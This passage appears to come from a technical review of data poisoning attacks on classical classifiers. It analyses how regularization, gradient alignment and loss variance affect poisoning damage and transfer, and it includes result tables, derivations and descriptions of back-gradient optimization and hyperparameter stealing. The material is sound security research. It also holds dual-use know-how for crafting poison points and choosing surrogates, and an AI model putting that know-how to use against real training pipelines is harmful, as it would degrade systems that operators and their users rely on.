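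Poison points also move much further than the argument for $S$ allows for. In the evasion experiments on digits, an altered image stays within a distance of 5 of the original. A poison image must only keep its pixels between 0 and 1, and two such images can be as much as 28 apart. In a test with two features, Biggio and colleagues drew two classes from normal distributions centred 3 units apart and confined the attack to a square reaching 4 units from the origin in each direction. On the linear SVM, the poison point moved until it reached a corner of the square. Even the nearest corner is about 4.7 units from the centre of the class the point started in, which is more than the distance between the class centres. They needed the square because the validation error of a linear SVM keeps rising as the point moves outwards. With the RBF kernel, the attack stopped at a local maximum instead, because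 similarity to distant points fades to zero.

In the one-feature ridge example, the linear approximation is inaccurate over such distances. If the attacker moves the poison point from $x_c=1$ to $x_c=5$, the approximation based on the gradient at the starting point predicts that the average squared loss on the clean data rises by 0.10 at $\alpha=0$ and by 0.07 at $\alpha=100$. The actual rises are 0.44 and 0.09, so the loss increases almost five times as much at $\alpha=0$ as at $\alpha=100$. In this case $S$ ranks the victims correctly but badly underestimates the benefit of the penalty. Neither victim misclassifies a clean point.

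Demontis and colleagues also observe that their poison digits differ visibly from the original images when computed on strongly regularized SVMs, but hardly differ when computed on weakly regularized ones. A strongly regularized victim responds more linearly to a given movement of the poison points, at least in the ridge example, but the attack moves those points further.

The gradient also leaves out the harm that the flipped label does before the point moves. That harm is part of the first term of the linear approximation, the victim's loss with the starting point already in its training set. And $S$ describes only one poison point at the start of the attack, whereas a real attack may add more than a hundred, each of which changes the victim before the next is added.

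### White-box poisoning of digits

Demontis and colleagues tested the prediction on images of handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each victim had 500 clean training images. The attacker used 1,000 others as validation data, and the researchers measured test error on a further 1,000. They averaged the results over 10 random splits of the data. A poisoning fraction of 5% means about 26 poison points.

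The table gives the test error in percent, with the weakly regularized victim (H) before the strongly regularized one (L).

| Victim on digits, H / L | Clean | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 4 / 4 | 30 / 6 | 33 / 7 | 34 / 9 |
| Logistic regression | 4 / 5 | 24 / 9 | 27 / 15 | 31 / 28 |
| Ridge classifier | 5 / 5 | 15 / 12 | 21 / 18 | 32 / 32 |
| RBF SVM | 3 / 3 | 21 / 5 | 28 / 7 | 37 / 14 |

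At 5% poisoning, the strongly regularized version of every learner makes fewer errors than the weakly regularized (H) version. The difference is very large for both SVMs and for logistic regression, and strong regularization adds at most one point of clean error. Demontis and colleagues found that the H version of each learner has the larger $S$, so at this fraction the version with the larger gradient has the higher error in all four pairs. With only two settings per learner, we can't tell from their data whether the error grows smoothly with $S$.

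As the attacker adds more poison, the advantage disappears for two of the learners. The error of the strongly regularized logistic regression triples between 5% and 20% poisoning, while that of the weakly regularized one rises by only seven points. The two ridge classifiers end with the same error.

The two ridge settings may converge because they are close together, but the distance between settings does not explain the rest of the table. The logistic pair differs 1,000-fold in $C$ and ends three points apart, whereas the RBF pair differs 100-fold and ends 23 points apart.

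The weakly regularized SVMs and logistic regression take most of their damage from the first 26 points, while their strongly regularized counterparts degrade more gradually. This gradual decline fits the earlier result for linear classifiers with a very strong penalty, because each added poison point turns the weight vector a little further. A single value of $S$ per victim can't capture this difference, because it ranks the victims the same way at every poisoning fraction.

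Regularization also hindered an attack in a rather different setting. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) tested backdoor-style poisoning on networks trained on CIFAR images. When the size of input gradients was penalized, the attacker needed a much larger share of poison, but every increase in the penalty lowered test performance.

The strongly regularized linear SVM appears resistant partly because the white-box attack on it is weak. At 20% poisoning, its error is 9% if the attacker computes the poisoning points on the SVM itself, but 26% if the attacker computes them on strongly regularized logistic regression. Gradient ascent can settle in a poor local maximum, so a white-box attack is not always the worst case. With the points from logistic regression, the weakly regularized SVM reaches 40% error, so strong regularization still helps, though much less than the white-box results suggest.

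### Faces, and what the significance tests can show

The second dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, contains internet photographs of well-known people. Demontis and colleagues kept the six people with the most pictures and trained the victims to tell the most photographed one from the other five. That gave 530 positive and 758 negative images. Each of the 10 repetitions used 300 images for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

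| Victim on faces, H / L | Clean | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 14 / 17 | 27 / 19 | 38 / 23 | 44 / 30 |
| Logistic regression | 13 / 15 | 37 / 31 | 40 / 38 | 44 / 43 |
| Ridge classifier | 16 / 15 | 40 / 32 | 42 / 35 | 44 / 39 |
| RBF SVM | 14 / 14 | 34 / 18 | 39 / 20 | 46 / 28 |

The SVMs again keep most of their advantage, and logistic regression again loses it. Part of the convergence here is a ceiling effect. Always predicting the more common class gives an error of about 41% on these images, and all the weakly regularized victims do worse than that at 20% poisoning. On digits, where the two classes are about equally common, errors of around 32% are well below the 50% ceiling, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why the two ridge classifiers converge there.

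To check that the differences between H and L victims were not due to chance, Demontis and colleagues used a two-sided binomial test for each learner. A repetition counts as a success if the H victim has the larger error. If regularization made no difference, success and failure would be equally likely. Ten successes in ten repetitions then have a p-value of 0.002, nine 0.02, and eight 0.11.

On digits at 5% poisoning, the reported p-values are below 0.01 for the two SVMs and logistic regression, and 0.02 for the ridge classifier. With ten repetitions, a p-value below 0.01 requires the same result in all ten. So the H versions of the first three learners had the larger error in every repetition, and the H ridge classifier had it in nine.

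On faces, the p-values are below 0.01 for both SVMs, 0.02 for ridge and 0.10 for logistic regression. The last of these is close to the p-value for eight successes and is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The averages for logistic regression, 37% and 31%, still differ in the expected direction, but with ten repetitions the test has little power to confirm a difference of that size.

The test counts wins and ignores their size, so the ridge classifier's three-point difference on digits gets almost as low a p-value as the linear SVM's 24-point difference. It also assumes independent repetitions. On faces, each repetition uses 900 of only 1,288 images, so the repetitions overlap heavily and the p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

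A more serious gap is that Demontis and colleagues tested the white-box differences only at 5% poisoning, where most of them are large. At 20%, they tested instead whether attacks transfer differently from strongly and weakly regularized surrogates. The differences were significant for every learner on digits and for none on faces. So no test covers the white-box differences at the fraction where the advantage of strong regularization fades for logistic regression and ridge.

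### Properties of the data as a rival predictor

At 5% poisoning, the error of the ridge classifier with $\alpha=100$ rose by 7 points on digits and 17 points on faces, while that of the linear SVM with $C=0.01$ rose by 2 points on both. The comparison is rough, but the data can evidently matter as much as the penalty, at least for some learners.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attributed differences in poisoning damage mainly to the data. They ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, with full knowledge of the victim and a number of poison points equal to 3% of the clean set. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed by more than a factor of ten between datasets.

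They explain these differences with three quantities that they measure along the clean model's weight vector $w_c$. The separability is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and the standard deviation is the spread of scores within the classes. The projected constraint size is the range of scores that permitted poison points can reach. To compare datasets, they divide the separability by each of the other two. A dataset should be hard to poison if both ratios are high.

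| Dataset (linear SVM) | Clean error, % | Rise in error, points | Separability / std. deviation | Separability / constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
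| Enron (e-mail) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The permitted poison points cover a range of scores about 100 times as wide as the gap between the classes on Enron, but only about four times as wide on the digits 1 and 7. Clean error is a poor guide to how much poisoning raises the error, since filtered Enron has both the lowest clean error of all the datasets and the largest rise.

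The theoretical argument uses a short chain of inequalities. Let $h_c$ be the clean model, $h_p$ the poisoned one, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the clean and poison distributions, and $\varepsilon$ the amount of poison relative to the clean data.

1. For the hinge loss, every misclassified point costs at least 1, so the error of $h_p$ is at most its clean loss $L(h_p;\mu_c)$.
2. Adding the poison's loss can only increase this, so the error is at most $L(h_p;\mu_c)+\varepsilon L(h_p;\mu_p)$.
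3. Training chose $h_p$ to minimize exactly this sum, so the clean model's sum, $L(h_c;\mu_c)+\varepsilon L(h_c;\mu_p)$, is at least as large.
4. No permitted point can cost the clean model more than the loss at the edge of the permitted range. For the hinge loss this gives

$$\text{error}(h_p)\le L(h_c;\mu_c)+\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\text{constraint size}\bigr).$$

The first term is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and the second is small when the permitted range is narrow. Unlike the bound behind $S$, this bound does not require a linear approximation in the poison point's position, and it holds for any number of poison points within the budget.

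The penalty moves the two terms in opposite directions. Smaller weights compress all scores, which reduces the constraint size, but they also leave more clean points short of the margin, which raises the clean loss. As the weights approach zero, the clean hinge loss approaches 1 and the bound no longer excludes anything.

Suya and colleagues also solved a one-dimensional case exactly, in which both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. The optimal attack puts every poison point at one of the two ends of the permitted range, much like the points in Biggio's test that moved to the corner of the square. If the budget is large enough to reverse the sign of the weight, the victim's error becomes 1 minus its clean error. Otherwise the attack can only shift the boundary. The proof allows the weight only the values $+1$ and $-1$ and sets the penalty to zero, so regularization plays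 no role in this result.

Their evidence that the data properties cause the difference is limited, and they claim only a correlation. They use only seven datasets, two of which are versions of Enron. Over all of Adult's test points, the ratios followed the final error rather than the rise in error, so for Adult the table uses only the test points that the clean model classifies correctly.

In one experiment on Enron, Suya and colleagues deliberately raised the ratio of separability to constraint size from 0.01 to 0.11 by applying two filters that discard outlying training points, which narrowed the permitted range. Poisoning then raised error by 25.6 points instead of 31.9. Their theory predicts a drop, but this elevenfold increase in the ratio removed only a fifth of the damage, while the ratio of separability to standard deviation stayed at 1.18.

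An operator has to work with the data at hand but can choose $C$ or $\alpha$, and gradient size is relevant to that choice. The data properties may be more useful to an attacker deciding whether a particular victim is worth attacking, because the attacker can estimate them from surrogate data alone and they gave similar rankings for the SVM and logistic regression.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only change training labels and wants one chosen test point misclassified. They define the robustness of a dataset as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives the attacker's answer on that point. This definition does not involve the training objective, including its regularization penalty. They prove that deciding whether the number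 is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. They compute lower and upper bounds instead.

Gupta and colleagues compared three loss functions but did not vary the strength of regularization. Their results still suggest that the training procedure matters. On pen-written digits, they changed an average of about 11 of 1,404 labels per test point, and the retrained classifier gave the attacker's answer for only 17% of the test points. On a set of film-review sentences, they changed about a quarter of the labels, and the attack succeeded for 99% of the test points. The label changes guarantee only that a suitable linear classifier exists. Training may settle on a different one, and the regularization penalty helps determine which.

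## Gradient alignment and loss variance between surrogate and victim

Gradient size $S$ depends only on the victim, so it cannot explain why poison from one surrogate harms a given victim more than poison from another. Demontis and colleagues add two quantities that involve the surrogate. Gradient alignment, $R$, measures how closely the direction of the surrogate's gradient matches that of the victim's. Loss variance, $V$, measures how much the surrogate's loss varies with the training sample the attacker collects.

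### Defining alignment and variance

Under the linear approximation used to derive $S$, a white-box attack raises the victim's loss by $\varepsilon S$, and no transfer attack raises it by more. Dividing the transfer increase by the white-box increase gives

$$R=\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell^{\,\top}\,\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At $R=1$ the transfer attack does as much damage as the white-box attack. At $R=0$ it does none, to a first approximation, and a negative $R$ means that it lowers the victim's loss. For poisoning, both gradients are poisoning gradients of the validation loss, one computed through the surrogate's training and one through the victim's.

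The victim's loss therefore rises by $\varepsilon SR$. The rise is $3\varepsilon$ for a victim with $S=10$ and $R=0.3$, but only $0.9\varepsilon$ for a victim with $S=1$ and $R=0.9$. An attack can do little damage to a victim that is well aligned with the surrogate, because $R$ is the fraction of the white-box damage that the attacker achieves and $S$ determines the size of the white-box damage.

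In the digit experiment, poison points computed on the strongly regularized ridge classifier closely resemble those computed on strongly regularized logistic regression and have little in common with those computed on the weakly regularized linear SVM. Yet at 5% poisoning, the ridge points raise the SVM's error from 4% to 22% and the logistic model's only from 5% to 8%. White-box attacks raise the SVM's error to 30% and the logistic model's to 9%, so the ridge points do almost as much harm to the logistic model as the white-box attack, but neither does much.

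Loss variance is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given attack point over different training sets $D$ from the same distribution:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_D\{\ell(y,x,\hat w)^2\}-\mathbb{E}_D\{\ell(y,x,\hat w)\}^2 .$$

If surrogates trained on three different training sets have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at the same point, the loss variance $V$ is about 0.027. Demontis and colleagues estimated $V$ from ten training sets in their evasion experiments. They expected a high $V$ to hinder transfer because the attacker climbs towards a local maximum of the surrogate's loss. If resampling the training data moves that maximum, the attack may fail even against the same learner trained on other data.

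$R$ can be compared across learners, while $S$ and $V$ can be compared only between models from the same learning algorithm, partly because different learners' losses have different scales. The attacker maximizes the hinge loss when attacking an SVM and the logistic loss when attacking logistic regression. Doubling a loss function doubles $S$ and quadruples $V$, but leaves $R$ unchanged. In an evasion example from Demontis and colleagues, the weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest $S$ of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

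An attacker can compute $V$ from surrogate data alone. Computing $S$ requires access to the victim, and computing $R$ requires access to both models.

### How similar the poison points are

Demontis and colleagues also compared the finished poison points. For each pair of models, they correlated the change the attack made to the starting image when computed on the surrogate with the change it made when computed on the victim. This correlation, $\rho$, is related to $R$, which compares gradients at the starting point rather than the attacks' end results. The table gives $\rho$ for the linear models on digits at 20% poisoning.

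| Surrogate | SVM-H | SVM-L | Logistic-H | Logistic-L | Ridge-H | Ridge-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-H | .36 | .49 | .30 | .24 | .28 | .31 |
| SVM-L | .31 | .50 | .34 | .30 | .32 | .36 |
| Logistic-H | .23 | .35 | .48 | .46 | .47 | .49 |
| Logistic-L | .16 | .30 | .46 | .92 | .82 | .87 |
| Ridge-H | .18 | .33 | .48 | .84 | .87 | .88 |
| Ridge-L | .20 | .37 | .50 | .88 | .85 | .93 |

Strongly regularized logistic regression and ridge produce very similar poison points, with a correlation of .87 or .88 depending on which is the surrogate. The strongly regularized SVM's poison points correlate with theirs at only .30 to .37. Poison points from two such SVMs trained on different images correlate at .50, compared with .92 for logistic regression and .93 for ridge. An attacker who knew the SVM's exact settings but not its training data would therefore have only a rough idea of the poison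 point that would damage it most.

### Why strongly regularized linear models converge

A short derivation explains why different linear learners might agree when the penalty is strong, though Demontis and colleagues don't give one. Suppose the classifiers have no offset, and let $m=\sum_i y_ix_i$ over the training set, including the poison.

1. The SVM's weights are $\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$, and every coefficient $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ if every example falls short of the margin. Then $w=Cm$. This holds exactly as long as $C\,y_i\,m\cdot x_i<1$ for every example.
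2. For logistic regression, setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives $w=C\sum_i(1-p_i)\,y_ix_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the example's label. As $C$ falls, all the scores approach zero, each $p_i$ approaches one half, and $w$ approaches $\tfrac{C}{2}m$.
3. The ridge classifier solves $(X^\top X+\alpha I)\,w=m$. Once $\alpha$ far exceeds the largest squared singular value of the data, $w$ is close to $m/\alpha$.

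Under strong regularization, the weight vectors of ridge, the SVM and logistic regression all point in nearly the same direction as $m$, the sum of the training examples multiplied by their labels, so the classifiers make nearly the same decisions. For example, two training examples, $(3,0)$ and $(1,1)$, both labelled $+1$, give $m=(4,1)$, which lies 14.0° from the first axis. The ridge weights lie at 63° without a penalty and at 14.7° with $\alpha=100$. The SVM weights lie at 45° when $C$ is large and at 14.0° when $C=0.01$. The logistic regression weights lie at 14.2° when $C=0.01$.

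The poisoning gradients converge as well. Moving a poison point by $\delta$ changes $m$ by $y_c\delta$ and the weights by $c\,y_c\delta$, where $c$ is $C$, $C/2$ or $1/\alpha$. When all scores are near zero, the loss has the same slope $-k$ at every validation example, with $k$ equal to 1 for the hinge loss, ½ for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss. The poisoning gradient is then

$$-\,c\,k\,y_c\sum_v y_vx_v .$$

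Its direction depends only on the validation data and the poison point's label, so $R$ tends to 1 between any two of these learners if the attacker's validation images are representative. Its length is proportional to $ck$, so $S$ tends to zero. But the victim's errors can still rise, as they did in the one-feature ridge example.

When training does not penalize the offset, ridge and logistic regression tend instead towards the difference between the averages of the two classes. The SVM does the same only if the classes are equally large. Its coefficients must satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0$, so the examples of a larger class cannot all have the coefficient $C$. The SVM then weights them so that the two weighted class averages lie as close together as possible. The face data contain more negative than positive images, so even an extremely strong penalty would not make the SVM agree with the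 other two learners.

The digit correlations fit the argument for logistic regression and ridge but not for the SVM, probably because the penalty at $C=0.01$ is still too weak. The SVM reaches the limit only if $y_i\,m\cdot x_i$ stays below 100 for every image. With about 250 images of each digit, an 8 can therefore overlap with the other 8s by at most 0.4 more, on average, than with the 9s, where a pixel that is fully bright in both images counts as 1. Real 8s and 9s almost certainly differ by more than that. Many images then lie beyond the margin and get a coefficient of zero, so they drop out of the sum and $w$ no longer points along $m$.

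Ridge at $\alpha=100$ is probably not at its limit either. The largest squared singular value of the data is at least the average of $y_i\,m\cdot x_i$ over the training set, so if that average exceeds 100, the penalty does not dominate. The agreement between ridge and logistic regression therefore needs another explanation, and the shapes of their losses supply one. For an example with $s=y f(x)$, the logistic loss near $s=0$ is approximately

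$$\log(1+e^{-s})\approx \tfrac18\,(s-2)^2+\text{constant}.$$

This is a squared loss with target scores of $\pm2$ instead of $\pm1$. Logistic regression with hyperparameter $C$ therefore behaves much like ridge with $\alpha=4/C$ and doubled scores, as long as most scores stay below about 2. At $C=0.01$ the equivalent $\alpha$ is 400. Ridge's poison points seem to depend little on $\alpha$ in this region, since those for $\alpha=10$ and $\alpha=100$ correlate at .85 to .88. At $C=10$ the equivalent $\alpha$ would be 0.4, but the scores are then too large for the approximation to hold. The weakly regularized logistic model indeed correlates with both ridge classifiers at only about .5.

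The hinge loss has no such approximation because it is flat beyond the margin. Training on a different sample also changes which images contribute to the SVM's poisoning gradient, which may be why the best poison differs so much between two SVMs with identical settings. In ridge and logistic regression, nearly every image contributes, and the differences between samples average out.

The results of the face experiment partly fit this argument. Strongly regularized logistic regression and ridge again correlate well, at .68 to .70. But the strongly regularized SVM correlates better with ridge (.55 to .58) than with another copy of itself (.24), which the argument does not predict.

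### How much alignment explains

If $R$ worked perfectly, it would equal the share of the white-box damage that the transfer attack achieves. Demontis and colleagues tested this with two correlations across the 64 pairs of eight surrogates and eight victims.

| Pearson correlation of $R$ with | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two perturbations ($\rho$) | .65 | .45 |
| Ratio of transfer error to white-box error | .31 | .31 |

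Based on the squared correlations, a linear relation with $R$ accounts for about 42% of the variance in perturbation similarity on digits and 20% on faces, but only about a tenth of the variance in the error ratio on either dataset. In evasion on the same digits, the correlation with the error ratio was .91. The poisoning correlations of .31 are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01 in a permutation test), but they are too weak for $R$ to predict the error ratio well. The 64 pairs also share surrogates and victims, so they provide less evidence than 64 independent pairs would.

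Part of the problem is that the theory concerns the rise in loss, while the error ratio divides total errors, including those the victim makes without any poison. At 10% poisoning on digits, the white-box attack raises the error of the strongly regularized linear SVM from 4% to 7%. A transfer attack with no effect would leave the error at 4% and score a ratio of 0.57. Against the weakly regularized SVM, whose error the white-box attack raises to 33%, an equally ineffective attack scores 0.12. The ratio therefore makes failed attacks look more successful on resistant victims.

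Unlike a cosine, the ratio can also exceed 1. Points computed on strongly regularized logistic regression raise the same resistant SVM's error to 10%, a ratio of 1.43. Demontis and colleagues attribute such cases to smoother surrogates, on which gradient ascent may find better local maxima than on the victim. The derivation of $R$ assumes the white-box attacker has found the best possible step.

It also assumes that both attacks move the point by the same distance $\varepsilon$, which need not hold in poisoning. If the attack moves the point by $\hat d$ on the surrogate and $d$ on the victim, the linear approximation predicts a ratio of $R\,\hat d/d$. The factor $\hat d/d$ can be large, because poison digits move much further on strongly regularized SVMs than on weakly regularized ones.

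The published correlations $\rho$ and error rates can be used to check whether the finished poison points predict damage better than their starting gradients. Over the same 64 pairs on digits, $\rho$ correlates with the error ratio at about .41. The correlation rises to about .54 without the eight pairs in which the victim is the strongly regularized linear SVM. The correlation is low largely because of this one victim, whose white-box attack is too weak to be a useful baseline. Even without it, the similarity of the poison points accounts for less than a third of the variation in relative damage.

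### Loss variance in poisoning

In evasion, attacks crafted on surrogates with a high $V$ transferred worse than those crafted on more strongly regularized versions of the same learner, but the poisoning results on digits do not show this pattern. The transfer rates below are for 20% poisoning, and each is a surrogate's average over all the victims, including neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees).

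| Surrogate | H version | L version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 11% | 6% |
| RBF SVM | 13% | 10% |
| Logistic regression | 13% | 17% |
| Ridge classifier | 15% | 17% |

For both SVMs, the version with the higher $V$ is the better surrogate, while for logistic regression and ridge it is the worse one. These differences are significant, unlike those on faces, where the H and L rates differ by at most three points.

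Demontis and colleagues conclude that $V$ matters less than alignment for poisoning because the poisoning objective is relatively stable for most classifiers. An evasion attacker maximizes the loss on a single image, which can change a lot when the surrogate's training data change. A poisoning attacker maximizes a loss over 1,000 validation images, so much of the variation in individual scores cancels out. On digits, $V$ was roughly between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ per model, a standard deviation of about 0.003 to 0.01 in the loss. Variation that small probably doesn't move the local maxima very far.

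It is harder to believe that a higher $V$ helps an SVM surrogate, because the experiment varied $C$, which changes several things at once. The strongly regularized linear SVM is a poor surrogate on digits, but the poison computed on it is also weak against the SVM itself. The poison may therefore transfer poorly because the attack found poor poison points. With two settings per learner, Demontis and colleagues cannot separate this explanation from an effect of $V$.

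### Matching the victim's regularization

Since the attacker cannot measure $R$, Demontis and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that an evasion attacker use a strongly regularized surrogate, and that a poisoning attacker find out how strongly regularized the victim is and train the surrogate to match. In the first version of their paper, they explained that matching matters for poisoning because the local maxima of the poisoning objective move to very different regions of the feature space when the victim's regularization changes a lot. They later added an exception for strongly regularized logistic regression and ridge, which transfer better to linear classifiers in general than matching would suggest.

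On digits, the similarity of the poison points supports the rule if the attacker also knows the learner. For seven of the eight victims, the surrogate with the most similar poison points is the same learner with the same settings, although its lead is sometimes only .01. The rule fails by this measure on faces, where the strongly regularized ridge surrogate gives the most similar poison points for seven of the eight victims, including the weakly regularized logistic regression and RBF SVM.

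An attacker who does not know the victim's learning algorithm has a more basic problem. Complexity is comparable only within one learning algorithm, so "a similar level of regularization" has no clear meaning when the surrogate is a ridge classifier and the victim is an SVM. The relation $\alpha\approx4/C$ gives a rough conversion between ridge and logistic regression, but there is no similar conversion for the hinge loss except at extremely small $C$.

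*Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) shows how an attacker who knows the learner can recover its regularization hyperparameter $\lambda$ from a trained model. Training ends at a minimum of the objective, where the gradient of the loss plus $\lambda$ times the gradient of the penalty is zero. The attacker needs the training data and the learned weights to compute both gradients, and then only $\lambda$ is unknown. There is one equation for each weight, usually far more than needed, so the attacker solves for $\lambda$ by least squares.

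The one-feature ridge example used earlier, with ten clean points of each class at $x=\pm1$, shows how $\alpha$ can be recovered from the learned weight. At $\alpha=100$ the learned weight is $20/120\approx0.167$. At this weight, the gradient of the squared loss is $2(20w-20)\approx-33.3$ and that of the penalty is $2w\approx0.333$, so the two cancel only if the penalty is multiplied by $\alpha=100$. Wang and Gong prove that the estimate is exact when the weights are an exact minimum, and that a small deviation from the minimum causes a proportional error. They measured relative errors below $10^{-4}$ for several regression methods on six real datasets, and also demonstrated the attack on Amazon's commercial machine-learning service.

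They considered a different attacker, a customer who uploads training data to a cloud service and wants to learn the hyperparameter that the service keeps secret. This attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, but must first extract the weights by querying the model if those are secret too. The transfer attacker of Demontis and colleagues has none of this.

Substitute data are a poor replacement for the victim's training data. In the ridge example, suppose the attacker knows the victim's weight exactly but has a sample whose points lie at $x=\pm1.1$ instead of $\pm1$. For a victim at $\alpha=100$, the attacker's estimate is 108, which is good enough for choosing a surrogate. For a victim at $\alpha=1$, it is $-1.1$, which is impossible for a penalty. The error is about as large as the mismatch in the data, which is small compared with a strong penalty but larger than a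 weak one. This attacker could therefore recognize a strongly regularized victim but could not tell how weakly regularized another victim is.

An operator who publishes weights can also round them. In the same example, rounding the weight to 0.2 changes the estimate from 100 to 80. Wang and Gong found that rounding protects a penalty on squared weights, which all the learners here use, better than a penalty on absolute weights. It also protects models trained with the logistic loss better than those trained with the ordinary hinge loss, so the SVM's $C$ is probably the easiest of these hyperparameters to steal.

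An attacker who has no access to the victim but has similar data could still imitate the operator's hyperparameter search. Operators often use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and keeps the setting with the best average result. The attacker can run the same search and may arrive at a similar value. But settings with similar clean accuracy may behave very differently under attack. On digits, the two linear SVMs have the same clean error, so the operator's search could settle on one value of $C$ and the attacker's on the other. The attacker may do better with strongly regularized logistic regression or ridge, which have the highest transfer rates on digits, than by trying to match an unknown $C$.

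## Measured transfer among SVMs, logistic regression, ridge and small networks

The usual formula for the poisoning gradient is impractical for neural networks because it contains the inverse of the Hessian. A linear classifier on digit images has a Hessian with about 600,000 entries. The convolutional network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has more than 450,000 weights, so its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries. The formula also holds only at an exact minimum of the training objective, and practitioners usually stop training a network well before that point.

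### Working backwards through training

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid the inverse by treating training as a fixed number $T$ of gradient descent steps, each of which changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla_w\mathcal{L}$. Every step depends smoothly on the poison point $x_c$, so their method, back-gradient optimization, can apply the chain rule through the whole sequence, from the last step to the first.

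1. Train for $T$ steps. Let $v$ be the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final weights, and set a second vector $u$ to zero.
2. Subtract $\eta(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w\mathcal{L})\,v$ from $u$, then subtract $\eta(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})\,v$ from $v$.
3. Undo one training step by adding $\eta\nabla_w\mathcal{L}$ to the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all $T$ training steps are undone. The vector $u$ is then the poisoning gradient.

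Step 2 needs only the products of the two matrices with $v$. Each product can be computed from the difference between two nearby training gradients, without the matrix. Step 3 avoids storing the weights from every stage of training. It is slightly inexact because it uses the gradient after the training step instead of the gradient before it, but the error shrinks with the square of $\eta$.

Stopping after $T$ steps also regularizes the surrogate. Suppose the objective is quadratic and the cross-derivative stays constant. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the backward pass then multiplies by

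$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

where the exact formula multiplies by $1/h$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $T=100$, both factors are 0.1 at $h=10$. At $h=0.1$ the exact factor is 10 but the truncated one is only 0.95, about what it would be if a penalty had added $1/(\eta T)=1$ to the curvature. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for their small network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline, so their surrogates may behave like more strongly regularized models than their stated objectives suggest.

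### Two linear models and a small network

They tested transfer on two datasets. Spambase contains 4,601 e-mails, 1,813 of them spam, and records which of 54 words each e-mail contains. The other dataset describes the behaviour of 530 samples of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) and 549 harmless programs, using 400 yes-or-no features. In each of 10 repetitions, they trained on 100 examples, used 400 for validation and tested on the rest. They added at most 20 poison points, or 17% of the combined training set.

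When the attacker controlled 15% of the spam training data, white-box attacks raised the error of logistic regression and Adaline to as much as 30% and the error of the 10-unit network to 25%. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

Poison transferred well between the two linear models, less well from them to the network, and worst from the network to them. Gradient alignment alone can't explain why transfer was worse from the network than to it, because the cosine of the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. The difference might come from how far the attack moves the poison points. If an attack on the network stops after a small change to each point, a linear victim receives little more than a few mislabelled examples.

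A small test on digit images fits this explanation. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the convolutional network on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added 10 poison points, just under 1% of the training set. The network's error barely rose. The same attack on logistic regression raised its error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. The poison digits for logistic regression had visible changes, but those for the network looked just like the originals.

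Neither set of poison digits transferred. The points made against logistic regression had no effect on the network, and those made against the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random flips did. With so few poison points and only five repetitions, the test could not have detected a small effect.

None of these experiments varied the strength of regularization, so the differences between learners could partly reflect how strongly each was regularized.

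### Digits at 20% poisoning

Demontis and colleagues measured how poison from each of eight surrogates affected thirteen victims. The table gives the test error, in percent, of seven of these victims on the digits 8 and 9 after 125 poison points were added to their 500 clean training images. The surrogates were trained on different images. In the white-box row, the attacker used the victim itself as the surrogate.

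| Surrogate | SVM-H | SVM-L | Logistic-L | Ridge-L | RBF-H | RBF-L | Network-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-H | 29 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 12 |
| SVM-L | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Logistic-H | 33 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Logistic-L | 40 | 26 | 26 | 31 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ridge-H | 35 | 14 | 20 | 25 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Ridge-L | 41 | 23 | 24 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| RBF-H | 37 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 42 | 4 | 8 |
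| RBF-L | 15 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| White-box | 34 | 9 | 28 | 32 | 37 | 14 | – |
| No poison | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Strongly regularized logistic regression and ridge are the most harmful surrogates for every linear victim. They also raise the error of the weakly regularized logistic and ridge classifiers, which are not in the table, to between 33% and 37%. The two surrogates produce similar poison points, for reasons explained in earlier sections.

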